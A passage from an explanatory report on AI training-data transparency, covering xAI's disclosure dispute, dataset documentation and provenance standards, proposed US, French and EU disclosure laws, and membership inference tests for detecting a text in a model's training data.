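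xAI has since published more about its sources in Europe. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is dated 8 July, while the appeal was pending. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that xAI reported using all six categories of source he compared, as did OpenAI and Meta. In a version updated for Grok 4.6, xAI mentions "licensed visual content, creator-sourced content" and datasets made to order for AI training. It can hardly maintain that these categories are secret. The suppliers' names may still be, since the EU template lets developers withhold them.

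Timing also affects the property claim. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found no taking where the company handed over data after Congress made clear that the government could disclose it. xAI says it began training Grok 4.1 in about May 2025, roughly eight months after California's governor signed AB 2013. It has a better argument about Grok 1, which it began training in August 2023, before the bill was introduced.

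Developers want to hide their sources from potential litigants as well as competitors. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) notes that copyright lawsuits have given developers a reason to be opaque. A novelist who learned which pirate site supplied her book could use that information to sue, but not to build a better model. Fear of such a lawsuit is a weak basis for a trade secret claim, because xAI itself explains its claim in terms of the information's value to a competitor.

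Some suppliers' names are probably trade secrets and many are not, so a court would have to consider them one at a time. AB 2013 has no procedure for handling names that may be secret, such as letting a developer give them to a regulator in confidence instead of publishing them. LawAI, a legal research institute, says confidentiality provisions in disclosure laws can make takings claims less likely to succeed.

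### Whether a vague filing settles the dispute

If California formally accepted xAI's short disclosure, xAI would no longer risk having to publish a secret, so its property claim would probably be moot. Its speech claim might survive, because xAI would still have to publish statements it would rather not make.

California has not accepted it, however, and a web page is not approved just because nobody has objected to it yet. Developers must also publish again for each new model or substantial modification. Even a promise from the attorney general might not end the risk, because the Unfair Competition Law also lets private parties sue if they have lost money or property.

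California's defence of the law may limit what the state can later demand. The more firmly its lawyers insist that a high-level description is enough, the harder it will be for them to tell a developer that "third parties" is too vague. If the state ordered xAI to name a particular supplier, the order would also give the company the concrete example of a threatened secret that Bernal found missing. Goodwin expects other companies to model their filings on those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

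## Data cards and provenance standards

A developer may have good internal records, which an auditor would hope to find, even when its public filing is vague. Developers and their suppliers can choose from several published formats for these records. Documentation such as a data card describes a dataset as it was when the description was written. A provenance standard defines fields that a seller fills in and hands over with the data, so that each later holder can add to the record and pass it on.

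### Datasheets and data cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet that lists their operating limits and test results. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and six colleagues proposed a similar document for datasets. Their form has more than fifty questions, from why the compiler made the dataset to who will maintain it. On origin, the compiler has to explain who created the dataset and for whom, who funded it, and how they acquired its contents. Other questions cover whether the data came directly from the people it describes or through third parties, whether the people described knew and consented, and whether anyone else has restricted its use. The form has no question about the third party's name, so a compiler who bought the data can truthfully answer "through a third party" without identifying the seller.

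Gebru and colleagues wanted people rather than software to fill in datasheets, because they hoped that writing the answers would make dataset creators think about what they were doing. This approach suits a research group that releases one dataset better than a company that receives a new delivery of data every week.

Google researchers Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson developed a more readable format in *Data Cards* (2022). They arranged the questions in layers, so that a reader can first learn whether a dataset contains personal data, then what kinds, and then how the compiler handled it. Google's *The Data Cards Playbook* provides a template. Near the top, it lists each author's name, team and role (owner, manager or contributor to the card), so readers know whom to ask.

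The people who make a dataset write its datasheet or data card, and nobody else has to check it. The most common version is the dataset card on Hugging Face. Yang, Liang and Zou examined 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024). Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Compilers seem to write better cards when they expect readers, or readers prefer datasets with good cards. In either case, private datasets are unlikely to have good cards, because they are meant to have few readers.

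The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI, has tried to make the cards more demanding. It wants to catalogue datasets whose licences and history can be trusted. Its *Announcing the Open Trusted Data Initiative (OTDI) draft v0.1 dataset specification* calls for enough governance to be sure that the claimed licence is valid for the whole dataset, which is more than most cards offer. However, the AI Alliance adapted its card from Hugging Face's, and contributors can write "N/A" in optional sections where they have nothing to enter.

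An official standard is also on the way. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) is an outline from NIST, the US government's standards institute, built around templates for documenting datasets and models. It includes only fields that already have broad support and leaves most of the guidance on filling them in until later. That is probably the quickest way to get agreement, but a "source" field is of little use until people agree on how specific the answer has to be.

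### How much developers document

The best measure of transparency among developers of large models is a yearly index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The researchers had approached 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on their flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports on six others from public documents, partly using an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

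The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. The average fell partly because the test was harder, as the researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies also withdrew information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

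Twelve of the indicators concern how a company acquired its data. For public datasets, licensed data, user data, newly commissioned human work and synthetic data, a company has to name its five largest sources. It can earn further points by explaining, for example, what it paid for licensed data and how it treated the people who wrote data for it. The average score on these twelve indicators was 31%. IBM (100%), AI21 Labs (92%) and Writer (58%), which sell mainly to businesses, earned most of the points. The other ten companies averaged 15%. Google and Meta got 33%, Anthropic 25%, and Alibaba, Amazon and DeepSeek 17%. OpenAI earned one of the twelve points, and Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none.

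Only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. Wan and colleagues generally awarded a point if a contract prohibited disclosure and the company said so clearly, so a company could score highly without naming every supplier. But this also means that confidentiality agreements don't easily explain the low scores, since a company could generally have earned the point by citing its contract.

Copyright lawsuits discourage openness, but Wan and colleagues point out that the index's scores range from zero to full marks, so companies evidently have a choice. Business customers may explain part of the difference, because a bank that builds on a model must satisfy its own lawyers. The index covers flagship models as of May 2025, before the EU and California rules took effect, so it doesn't measure how developers responded to them. Its method also doesn't include checking a company's list of sources against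 its contracts.

### A label for data that changes hands

IBM also helped write the best-known provenance standard for purchased data. In November 2023 the Data & Trust Alliance, a nonprofit consortium of large companies, proposed eight standards, according to CMSWire's *Nothing is standard about standards*. Nineteen companies took part, including Pfizer and the audience-measurement firm Nielsen, according to IAPP's *Leading corporations proposed data provenance standards aims to enhance quality*. By July 2024 the Alliance had combined the eight standards into one record with 22 fields.

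The supplier, which the standard calls the issuer, fills in the record. Bobbit's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* lists the main fields: a title and unique identifier, the issuer and source, the dates of creation and issue, the format, and the method used to produce the data. Others cover confidentiality, the licence, intellectual property, and where a buyer may store and process the data. If the supplier built the dataset from earlier ones, it adds links to their records. An aggregator that merges three archives' collections should therefore link to three records, which a buyer could follow back to each archive. If one archive never wrote a record, or keeps it private, the buyer cannot use the records to trace that archive's data any further.

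Version 1.0 of the Data & Trust Alliance's standards has no field for a signature and assigns no one to check the entries. Software can test whether a required field is filled in and whether a date is correctly formatted, but someone who knows the data has to judge whether the entries are right. IBM's *Optimizing data governance with the Data & Trust Alliance Data Provenance Standards* (2024) describes a trial of the standards on the company's own intake of datasets. Developers and researchers filled in records for several kinds of data, then went through the entries with specialists from IBM's AI ethics teams. Some fields required legal knowledge. One question in the draft was whether the data was anonymised, which depends on the definition in each country's law, so IBM suggested that suppliers instead name the privacy tool they used.

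During the trial, the time IBM needed to clear data reportedly fell by 58% for third-party data and 62% for its own. IBM admits that other improvements it made at the same time contributed, so the standard's share of the saving is unknown. IBM had also helped design the standard it was testing. Its more useful observation is that public provenance information can be wrong or missing, and somebody then has to follow it up by hand.

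In 2025 the work moved to OASIS, which develops open technical standards. The *Call for Participation* lists Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat among the proposers of a new committee. The longer list in the *Technical Committee Charter* includes the US National Security Agency but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The committee planned to finish by late 2025 but did not approve a first draft until May 2026, with six votes, one more than it needed (OASIS, 2026). It invited comments until 12 June (*Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01*, 2026).

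The committee wants suppliers to be able to tag individual tables and columns as well as whole datasets. Finer tags would help a bank that keeps names in one column and balances in another. They would help less with a collection of novels, where the text of every book is in the same column and origin varies by row. The supplier would have to tag every book to track where each came from.

The standard may well become common among companies that buy data for ordinary business purposes. The OASIS charter reports that the AI Alliance has adopted it as part of its definition of trusted data and that Hugging Face's model cards now incorporate its fields. There is little sign so far that the largest model developers demand it from their suppliers.

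### One record, filled in

Suppose a broker sells a developer 20,000 recent English novels as text files and won't say where it got them. The table shows how an honest broker might fill in the main fields of version 1.0, with slightly simplified field names.

| Field | The broker's entry | What the developer learns about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Title and identifier | "Contemporary Fiction in English", with a unique number | Nothing |
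| Issuer | The broker's legal name | Who sold the files |
| Source, if different from the issuer | Empty | Nothing |
| Records of the source datasets | Empty | Nothing |
| Place of origin | Empty | Nothing |
| Period in which the data was generated | 1990–2021 | When the novels appeared, but not when someone copied them |
| Method | "Aggregated from third parties" | Somebody held the files before the broker |
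| Date of issue | 2 March 2026 | When the broker packaged the files |
| Location of consent documents | Empty | Nothing |
| Intellectual property | Contains copyrighted works | Somebody's permission may be necessary |
| Licence | The broker's commercial licence, which allows AI training | What the broker permits, whether or not it had the right to |
| Intended use | Pre-training of language models | Nothing |

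A novelist trying to find out how her book was acquired would need exactly the fields that are empty. The licence field is more misleading because it is filled in. A busy employee checking whether the developer may train on the data would see a licence that allows it and could easily stop there. But that licence comes from the broker, and the book's author or publisher may never have granted one.

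The record does not meet the standard. According to the CDP Institute's *Why data provenance standards are essential for modern marketing success* (2024), the issuer and source fields must identify the legal entity that created the data, even if a different organisation issues the dataset. The strongest practical argument for a standard is that the developer's software could reject the delivery automatically. A blank field gives the developer a reason to ask questions that might never come up under an ordinary contract, and to ask them before it pays, while the broker still wants the money.

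A less honest broker would enter its own name as the source. It could argue that it created the dataset by selecting and arranging the files, even though other people wrote them. The record would then pass an automatic check, and the developer would need some knowledge of the book trade to question how a data broker came to own 20,000 novels.

### Croissant and bills of materials

Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, describes datasets mainly so that software can load them. A Croissant file lists the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, along with each data file's location and checksum (a short code that changes if the file does). It also describes how the files fit together into records. An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data.

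Compilers can write a Croissant file themselves, but Hugging Face generates one automatically for many of its datasets from information it already has, which explains why the format spread so fast. If an uploader chose the wrong licence, as many on Hugging Face have, the generated file copies the mistake into a form that other software can read and repeat. Kaggle and OpenML, which also host datasets, support Croissant, and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, required it for new datasets in 2025.

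The checksums let an auditor check whether the developer still has the files that the record describes. They stop matching as soon as someone cleans, merges or filters the files, and whoever did so has to write a new Croissant file. The format doesn't require them to mention the old one. For the broker's novels, the file would list 20,000 accurate checksums and the broker's name under "creator".

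An AI bill of materials is a list of the parts of an AI system, including its datasets. It grew out of the lists that software companies keep to quickly find which products contain a faulty library. The two dominant formats are CycloneDX, from the security nonprofit OWASP, which added fields for AI models and datasets in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, which added them in version 3.0 in 2024.

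The developer usually compiles the list, often with software. SPDX has separate fields for the party that originated a dataset and the party that supplied it, so an accurate entry distinguishes a broker from its source. SPDX can also link a model to each dataset used to train it. Whoever compiles the list can enter NOASSERTION where they do not know the answer or do not want to commit to one. CycloneDX lets them mark a list of parts as complete, incomplete or unknown, record a component's ancestors, and sign the result. A developer who merges two datasets can record both as ancestors of the new one, but a careless developer can list only the merged dataset.

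An explicit "unknown" is better than a blank, because a blank might be an oversight. An auditor reading a bill of materials could count the unknowns and see which parts of the corpus to examine first. But a developer could enter NOASSERTION for every supplier and still have a valid file.

Bills of materials are common for software, partly because the US government began to press its suppliers for them after 2021, but they remain rare for training data. OASIS describes the work on AI bills of materials at OpenSSF, a software security foundation, as mainly about security. That work is relevant to poisoned data, but it does not require anyone to record what an author agreed to.

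### Signed credentials for single files

C2PA, named after the coalition of media and technology companies behind it, is a standard for signed records of where a media file came from. To create one of these records, called content credentials, a camera or editing program lists statements about the file, such as when a picture was taken and with which device, adds a fingerprint of the image, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A certificate from a trusted authority ties the key to a company or product.

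C2PA tracks changes better than the other formats. When someone crops a photograph, the editing program writes and signs a new record, which lists the original as an "ingredient" and can include the original's record. A collage can have twenty ingredients, each with its own history. A photographer can also attach a statement that nobody may use the picture for AI training, but the statement does not block such use.

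The coalition has published guidance for datasets and models, so a developer could in principle sign a record for an entire dataset and list its files as ingredients. But the files have usually lost their own credentials by then. Many websites strip them when someone uploads a picture, screenshots don't include them, and software that prepares training data typically keeps only the pixels. Leica, Sony and Google have put C2PA into cameras and phones, and OpenAI attaches credentials to the images its models generate, which could help a developer keep synthetic images out of its training data. C2PA provides little information about books, most of which predate the standard.

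Signing the scan of a printed book would not help much either. The signature could show when and where the scan was made, which would be good evidence against a claim that the file came from a pirate library, but it could not show that anyone had paid for the book.

Signed statements can also be false, as Nikon discovered in September 2025. A photographer used the multiple-exposure function of a Nikon Z6 III to make the camera sign a picture that had not come from a camera with C2PA. The cryptography worked properly, but the description the camera signed was wrong. Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

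### Certification by an outsider

Fairly Trained, a nonprofit founded in January 2024 by former Stability AI executive Ed Newton-Rex, certifies models whose developers did not rely on a copyright exception to train them. All the training data must be licensed from someone with the rights to it, owned by the developer, in the public domain, or under a suitable open licence. The developer must also keep records of the data used in each training run and have a process for checking its suppliers' rights to the data they provide. The developer pays a fee and submits a written account of its data, which people at Fairly Trained review.

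Of these schemes, this is the only one that the broker's novels should fail, because a developer that doesn't know where the broker got them can hardly have checked the broker's rights to them. Merging data also works against the developer under this scheme, because a model trained on a million licensed songs and a thousand unlicensed ones does not qualify.

But the review depends heavily on what the developer submits. Fairly Trained can withdraw a certificate if it learns that the developer's account was false, but it has no power to search the developer's servers, so an omitted dataset would probably go unnoticed until an employee or a lawsuit revealed it. The certificate has gone mostly to small companies that generate music or images. Bria AI, whose EU summary scored well on private data, was among the first nine companies certified. Developers that defend their training as fair use,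 as Anthropic did in court, cannot be certified, however good their records are.

### What a signature adds

These tools could be combined, with every supplier filling in and signing a full record and every buyer adding another. An auditor could then trace the data from the model back to the first seller. This would solve some problems. Nobody could quietly change a licence label partway down the chain, as often happens with public datasets, or later deny having made a statement. If the record included fingerprints of the files, a seller could not reuse it for different files. Cryptographic commitments extend the same idea to a whole dataset.

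But a signature proves only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, not that the statement is true. If the broker took its novels from a pirate library and signed a record stating that the publishers had supplied them, every signature down the chain would still be valid. Each later buyer would honestly sign a record whose first entry was false, and each signature would make the record look more convincing. Similarly, the compiler of Books3 could have signed its MIT licence, but the signature would not have shown that he had the right to license the books.

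Defenders of signed records have a good reply: signing a false statement creates liability. If a broker knowingly names the wrong publisher as its source in writing, a customer who relied on that statement can sue for fraud or breach of contract, and a consumer protection authority may investigate. Companies sign tax returns and customs declarations under similar conditions. Most of these aren't checked either, but they are reasonably accurate because lying on them is risky.

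Training data also lacks the outside checks that tax returns get. Tax authorities carry out audits and can compare a return with separate reports from employers and banks. A signed data record passes privately between a broker and a developer. The publisher it names never sees it, and the novelist doesn't know it exists. The developer is best placed to discover the lie but may not want to, because it would then be holding data it could no longer safely use. The strength of the liability threat therefore depends on how likely it is that someone with a reason to object will read the record.

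A cautious broker can also avoid liability without lying by answering "Aggregated from third parties" or NOASSERTION. These answers become more attractive as the consequences of a false statement become more serious, unless buyers refuse to accept them. Some brokers would not be worth suing, because a small company that sold one dataset and closed down cannot pay damages, regardless of what it signed.

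Developers already get some of this protection from the warranties in their contracts. A signed record improves on a general promise that the seller "has all necessary rights" when it names the source. If the broker has to state which publisher supplied which 4,000 titles and when, an auditor can call the publisher to check, which makes the record riskier to fake.

Specific records also carry a risk for the developer buying the data. If it accepts a record with an empty source field, it can't easily claim later that the broker deceived it, and an author's lawyer could use the record to show a court that the developer had noticed the gap and paid anyway. A developer that never asked for a record has no such document in its files. Unless a law or an important customer requires records, some developers may reasonably conclude that they are safer without them.

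## Whether public disclosure makes developers accountable

Lawmakers in the EU and California want developers to describe their training data so that people can protect their work and their personal details. Most of the accounts published so far are vague, but that doesn't settle whether better ones would work. The argument for disclosure has five premises:

1. The developer's statement is accurate.
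2. It is detailed enough to act on.
3. Somebody reads it.
4. That reader has a remedy, such as a lawsuit or a rival product to switch to.
5. The prospect of this changes what developers do.

The most systematic criticism comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues at Stanford, whose paper *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes three fallacies. The specification gap is requiring information that cannot achieve the law's stated goal. The enforcement gap is assuming that developers will comply, and do so truthfully, because the law requires it. The impact gap is assuming that accurate and useful information will change how developers behave. Campaigners often compare AI disclosure to nutrition labels, so Shen and colleagues looked at how well those labels have worked.

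### Accuracy

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began standardising nutrition labels in 1973. When it sampled products at random in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which also oversees food labels, nevertheless stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

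American consumers cannot sue over a false label under federal law, but competitors can. POM Wonderful, a juice company, sued Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice. A laboratory can measure how much pomegranate is in a bottle, but AI developers would struggle to bring similar cases against one another because no test of a finished model can reveal whether its developer had a licence for its training data.

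False statements can still be discovered. Shen and colleagues expect complaints from data workers and suppliers who know the facts, and a lawsuit can force a company to disclose internal records, as *Bartz* did with Anthropic. A published statement gives these people something to contradict. Readers can also compare filings, which is how OpenAI's conflicting dates for the start of its crawling were discovered. But nobody can show that a statement is wrong unless it is specific, and a phrase like "a diverse set of domains and contexts" is too vague to disprove.

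### Detail

Shen and colleagues identified the least information needed to achieve each goal of disclosure. AB 2013 and the EU template mostly require developers to describe the data and its supply chain. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her book needs a yes-or-no answer about that book, and none of the policies in the study requires developers to give one. Such an answer would also need a careful definition of what counts as a match, because a search for her exact words would miss a translation. Someone worried about the treatment of data labellers would need to know who did the work and what they earned, which neither law requires developers to publish.

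Orr argues that even a longer list of a dataset's contents would reveal little about why the developer chose them or how anyone could contest the choice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all run their own web crawlers, for example, but outsiders don't know what rules determine which pages the crawlers collect first. Research on crawlers suggests that such rules can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. A list of domains might show that imbalance without showing that somebody chose the rule behind it. Orr adds that people usually write documentation after building the dataset, and turn improvised decisions into a tidy story.

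The *Bartz* records support Orr's criticism, because they reveal why Anthropic switched from pirated books to printed ones, and neither the EU template nor AB 2013 requires developers to give such reasons. But the criticism matters more to someone studying bias than to a novelist, who can sue without knowing why a developer wanted her book. Requiring developers to publish their reasons could also backfire, because they would write them with lawyers in mind, and reasons are even harder to check than a list of sources. Emails and memos from the time are better evidence, but outsiders rarely see them without a court order or an inspection.

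Defenders of disclosure, including Blankvoort and colleagues, reply that small open developers already publish useful summaries, so the large developers' poor record shows weak enforcement rather than a flaw in disclosure itself. They want the AI Office to pursue the large developers and be more lenient with small ones that act in good faith. The rush of filings just as fines became possible partly supports their argument.

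The summaries for Apertus and SmolLM3 are useful largely because they name public datasets that anyone can download and search. Stricter enforcement could make developers publish the missing lists of domains, but the rules would have to change to make them name their private suppliers.

### Readers

Borrowers taking out a federal home loan in the United States face 50 different disclosure forms. According to Shen and colleagues, the forms overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending. Hardly anyone reads privacy policies, and a full account of a training corpus would be much longer than a privacy policy.

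But journalists, academics and nonprofits can read disclosures and explain them to everyone else, and Shen and colleagues recommend designing disclosures for them. This premise has the best support of the five so far. The AI Accountability Lab reads the EU summaries closely, and Johnston read Anthropic's Californian filing just as closely. Such readers are few, though, and they spend time searching for documents that a single official website could collect at little cost.

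### Remedies

In the United States, people who learn from a disclosure that a developer used their work have no legal claim if training is fair use and the developer bought its copy. AB 2013 hardly helps them, because they would have to show a loss caused by the developer's failure to disclose something, not by its use of their work. Shen and colleagues add that such plaintiffs could win only a court order or restitution, so most would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

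In Europe, *Like Company v Google* shows how a lack of evidence can weaken a rightsholder's case. A press publisher sued Google in Budapest, and the Hungarian court referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. In November, that court's adviser recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He still discussed training, and found that it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders.

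If the court agrees that the EU's exception for text and data mining covers training, a novelist who did not opt out would have no claim over a copy that the developer accessed lawfully. Her case would then depend on how the developer got the book, and the public summary reveals least about this.

Disclosure can still help people who don't want to sue. A publisher that finds its site on a list of scraped domains can opt out of future scraping or propose a licence.

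### What developers do in response

A developer that fully discloses its training data risks a copyright suit. In California, the penalty for a vague filing is likely to be small next to what Anthropic paid to settle one such suit, *Bartz*. Shen and colleagues conclude that some developers may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law. The EU's much larger fines make it expensive to file nothing, but developers still have an incentive to be vague.

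Companies can also comply with disclosure rules in ways that defeat their purpose. After American law began to require allergy labels to list sesame, more products listed it, because companies are less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. OpenAI's statement that some of its data "may be protected by copyright" is similarly safe to make, and it doesn't help any particular author. Customers also can't punish developers for bad practices if every good model depends on those practices. Shen and colleagues suggest, for instance, that every model that writes news well may have needed copyrighted text.

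When the FDA required food makers to list trans fats on labels from 2006, many changed their recipes. But they had other fats to use, and anyone could test the product. A developer cannot easily remove a book from a model it has already trained, though it can choose better sources for the next one. Anthropic switched to better sources long before either disclosure law took effect, apparently because it feared liability. This suggests that disclosure will change developers' behaviour mainly where it makes a successful lawsuit or a fine more likely.

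### A right to demand records

Lawmakers have proposed three ways to strengthen the weaker premises.

| Measure | Premises it strengthens | Main cost to developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to demand records | Detail, readers | Searching the data for each request | Bills in the US Congress |
| Presumption of use | Remedies, changed behaviour | Proving that they did not use a work | French bill passed by the Senate only; non-binding request from the European Parliament |
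| Confidential filing | Detail, readers, and accuracy if officials check | Compiling complete records | Partly in force in the EU; itemised lists only proposed |

The US Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), or TRAIN Act, is a bill that would let copyright owners demand records without first filing a lawsuit. A novelist, for example, would send the clerk of a federal court a proposed subpoena and a sworn declaration of her good-faith belief that the developer trained on her work. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena. The developer would then have to give her copies of her works that it used, or records that identify them with certainty.

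A copyright owner could use the subpoena to ask only about her own works, and she would need permission to show the material to anyone else. This confidentiality rule would protect the developer's secrets, but it might also stop authors from comparing what they received. If the developer ignored the subpoena, courts would presume that it had copied her work unless it proved otherwise. Courts could also penalise owners who made requests in bad faith.

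The bill would give the novelist the yes-or-no answer she cannot get now. It would not necessarily tell her where the developer got the book, because a record can identify a title without identifying its seller. The bill also does not provide for anyone to check a "no". The presumption would have little effect on a developer that admits copying and relies on fair use.

An owner could make a request easily, but the developer might have to search its whole corpus to answer it. A large company could build a search tool once and reuse it. The bill makes no exception for small companies, and it covers firms that fine-tune other people's models and contractors that curate training datasets. Two members of the House introduced a matching bill in January 2026. In June, LegiPlex's *US Federal House Bill HB7209* (2026) still listed that bill only as introduced. Both bills will lapse in early January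 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

### Presuming that a work was used

The French Senate unanimously passed a bill in April 2026 that would shift the burden of proof. Under the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if any indication from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. The provider could rebut the presumption, which would also apply to cases already under way.

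The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, also advises on bills. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) found no constitutional obstacle to a bill under which courts would presume that an AI developer had used a protected work. A single indication would be enough to trigger the presumption, such as a chatbot's answer, a scientific article or a fact uncovered in a foreign lawsuit. The developer could ask for a court-appointed expert to examine its evidence while protecting its trade secrets. The opinion stressed that courts would presume use, not infringement, so the developer could still argue that an exception covered what it did. The judge would then consider whether the developer had lawful access to the work.

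In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, objects that a developer cannot prove that it did not use a work. He fears that a mere resemblance between a work and a model's output would trigger the presumption of use almost every time and encourage opportunistic lawsuits. He also asks why France needs a presumption when a claimant can already request an expert.

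The presumption would decide who loses when the expert cannot tell. At present the author loses, although the developer has the records. Rudoni is right that the proof would be difficult, but it is not always impossible, because the developer would search its training data rather than the model's billions of parameters. It could defend itself if it had kept a complete inventory, but probably not if it had discarded the data or never known what was in it. That risk would give developers a strong reason to keep records.

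The cost to small developers would vary. The makers of an open model with a public corpus could answer most claims by searching the corpus. A start-up that builds an application on another company's model would be worse off, because the bill covers providers of systems as well as models, and the start-up may never have seen the training data. It would still need a lawyer, although the Conseil d'Etat notes that the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and might escape liability entirely.

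Mistral and AFNUM, a trade body, oppose the Darcos bill on AI and copyright, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry groups also warn that some models could leave France, but they gave no examples (Boero, *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*, 2026). A National Assembly committee adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026). The next day the Assembly ran out of time before it could vote, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

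The European Parliament's resolution of 10 March, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asked the Commission to propose that courts presume a provider used protected works if it had not fully met its transparency duties. The presumption would therefore depend on disclosure rather than on a clue in each case. A provider that lost would also pay the rightsholder's reasonable legal costs. Providers could rebut the presumption, which an earlier draft would not have allowed, and Communia's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026) welcomed the change. The proposal directly addresses the incentive to be vague, because a poor filing would weaken the developer's position in court.

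The resolution is not binding. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) promises only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rightsholders get information. Pressure on the Commission is growing. Germany and ten other member states called for new copyright legislation in November, according to Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026).

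### Confidential filing

A developer could also give a regulator the details it will not publish. The AI Act already partly provides for this. The Conseil d'Etat points out that developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they obtained and selected it. The AI Office can ask for this documentation, but the public cannot. The Act exempts most open-source models, which spares many small developers the work.

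A European Parliament resolution goes much further. It calls for developers to list every copyrighted item they trained on, and it suggests that an intermediary such as the EU's intellectual property office could notify the rightsholders. The novelist would then get an answer without having to suspect anything first. The resolution is less clear about secrecy, because one passage says the mere identity of the works used cannot be a trade secret, while another calls for trade secrets to be protected.

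Confidential filing largely removes the trade secret objection and gives someone the job of reading what developers file. It makes their statements more accurate only if officials check them, and the FDA gave up sampling food labels even though it employs many scientists. Shen and colleagues doubt that government agencies have enough AI experts to verify data disclosures. Without notification, a confidential file also does not improve the novelist's chances in court.

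An itemised list of copyrighted works would be expensive to compile. Copyright arises automatically, so the list would have to include almost every modern web page in the corpus, and many pages have no identifiable owner. Small developers could manage if the law let them cite a public dataset instead of listing its contents. Otherwise, they might bear a cost that a large company would barely notice.

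Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that individual licences can never cover most of the content in training data, and proposes a collective payment to creators instead. Mistral has also called for a levy. An author could then receive money without proving that a particular developer used her book, but the payment would not help her find out where the developer got it.

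## Testing a model for traces of its training data

American authors do not yet have a right to demand a developer's records without suing, so a novelist who suspects that a developer used her book can usually examine only the finished model. The several tests for traces of the book in the model require different amounts of access, and only some let an auditor work out how often the results would wrongly implicate a developer.

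### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It began as a way to attack people's privacy. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services. One dataset held hospital discharge records, where just learning that someone is in the data reveals something private.

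The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. At each point in the text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss is:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum of log p(each token, given the tokens before it)

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69. At 10%, it would be 2.30. Training lowers the loss on the training texts, so a text with a low loss is on average more likely to have been one of them. The auditor chooses a threshold and flags every text with a loss below it. According to *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), more elaborate tests also calculate a score and compare it with a threshold.

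A low loss can also mean that a text is easy to predict, as a standard copyright notice is for almost any model. Testers can correct for this by dividing the loss by a second model's loss on the same text, which shows whether the text is easy for models in general. They can also look only at the tokens to which the model gave the lowest probability, because an unfamiliar text usually contains a few very improbable tokens.

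The true positive rate is the share of used texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of unused texts that it flags. A looser threshold raises both. Researchers often summarise performance at all thresholds with AUROC, the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen used text as more likely to have been used than a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. A test with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor true positive rate at the strict thresholds needed to support an accusation.

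These tests often fail on models that memorise little. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, worked with a team that was training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, so they knew which books were in its training data. Two leading methods scored 0.51 and 0.52 on this model, compared with 0.86 and 0.88 in their inventors' experiments on other models. Larger models memorise more, but *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites an earlier theoretical result that the accuracy of membership inference falls towards guessing as the training set grows.

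### What it means when a test flags a book

Suppose a test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. An auditor applies it to 1,000 novels, 200 of which the developer used for training. The test flags 160 of the 200 used novels and 80 of the 800 unused ones, 240 in all. A flagged novel therefore has about a 67% chance of having been used, so one in three accusations based on the test would be wrong.

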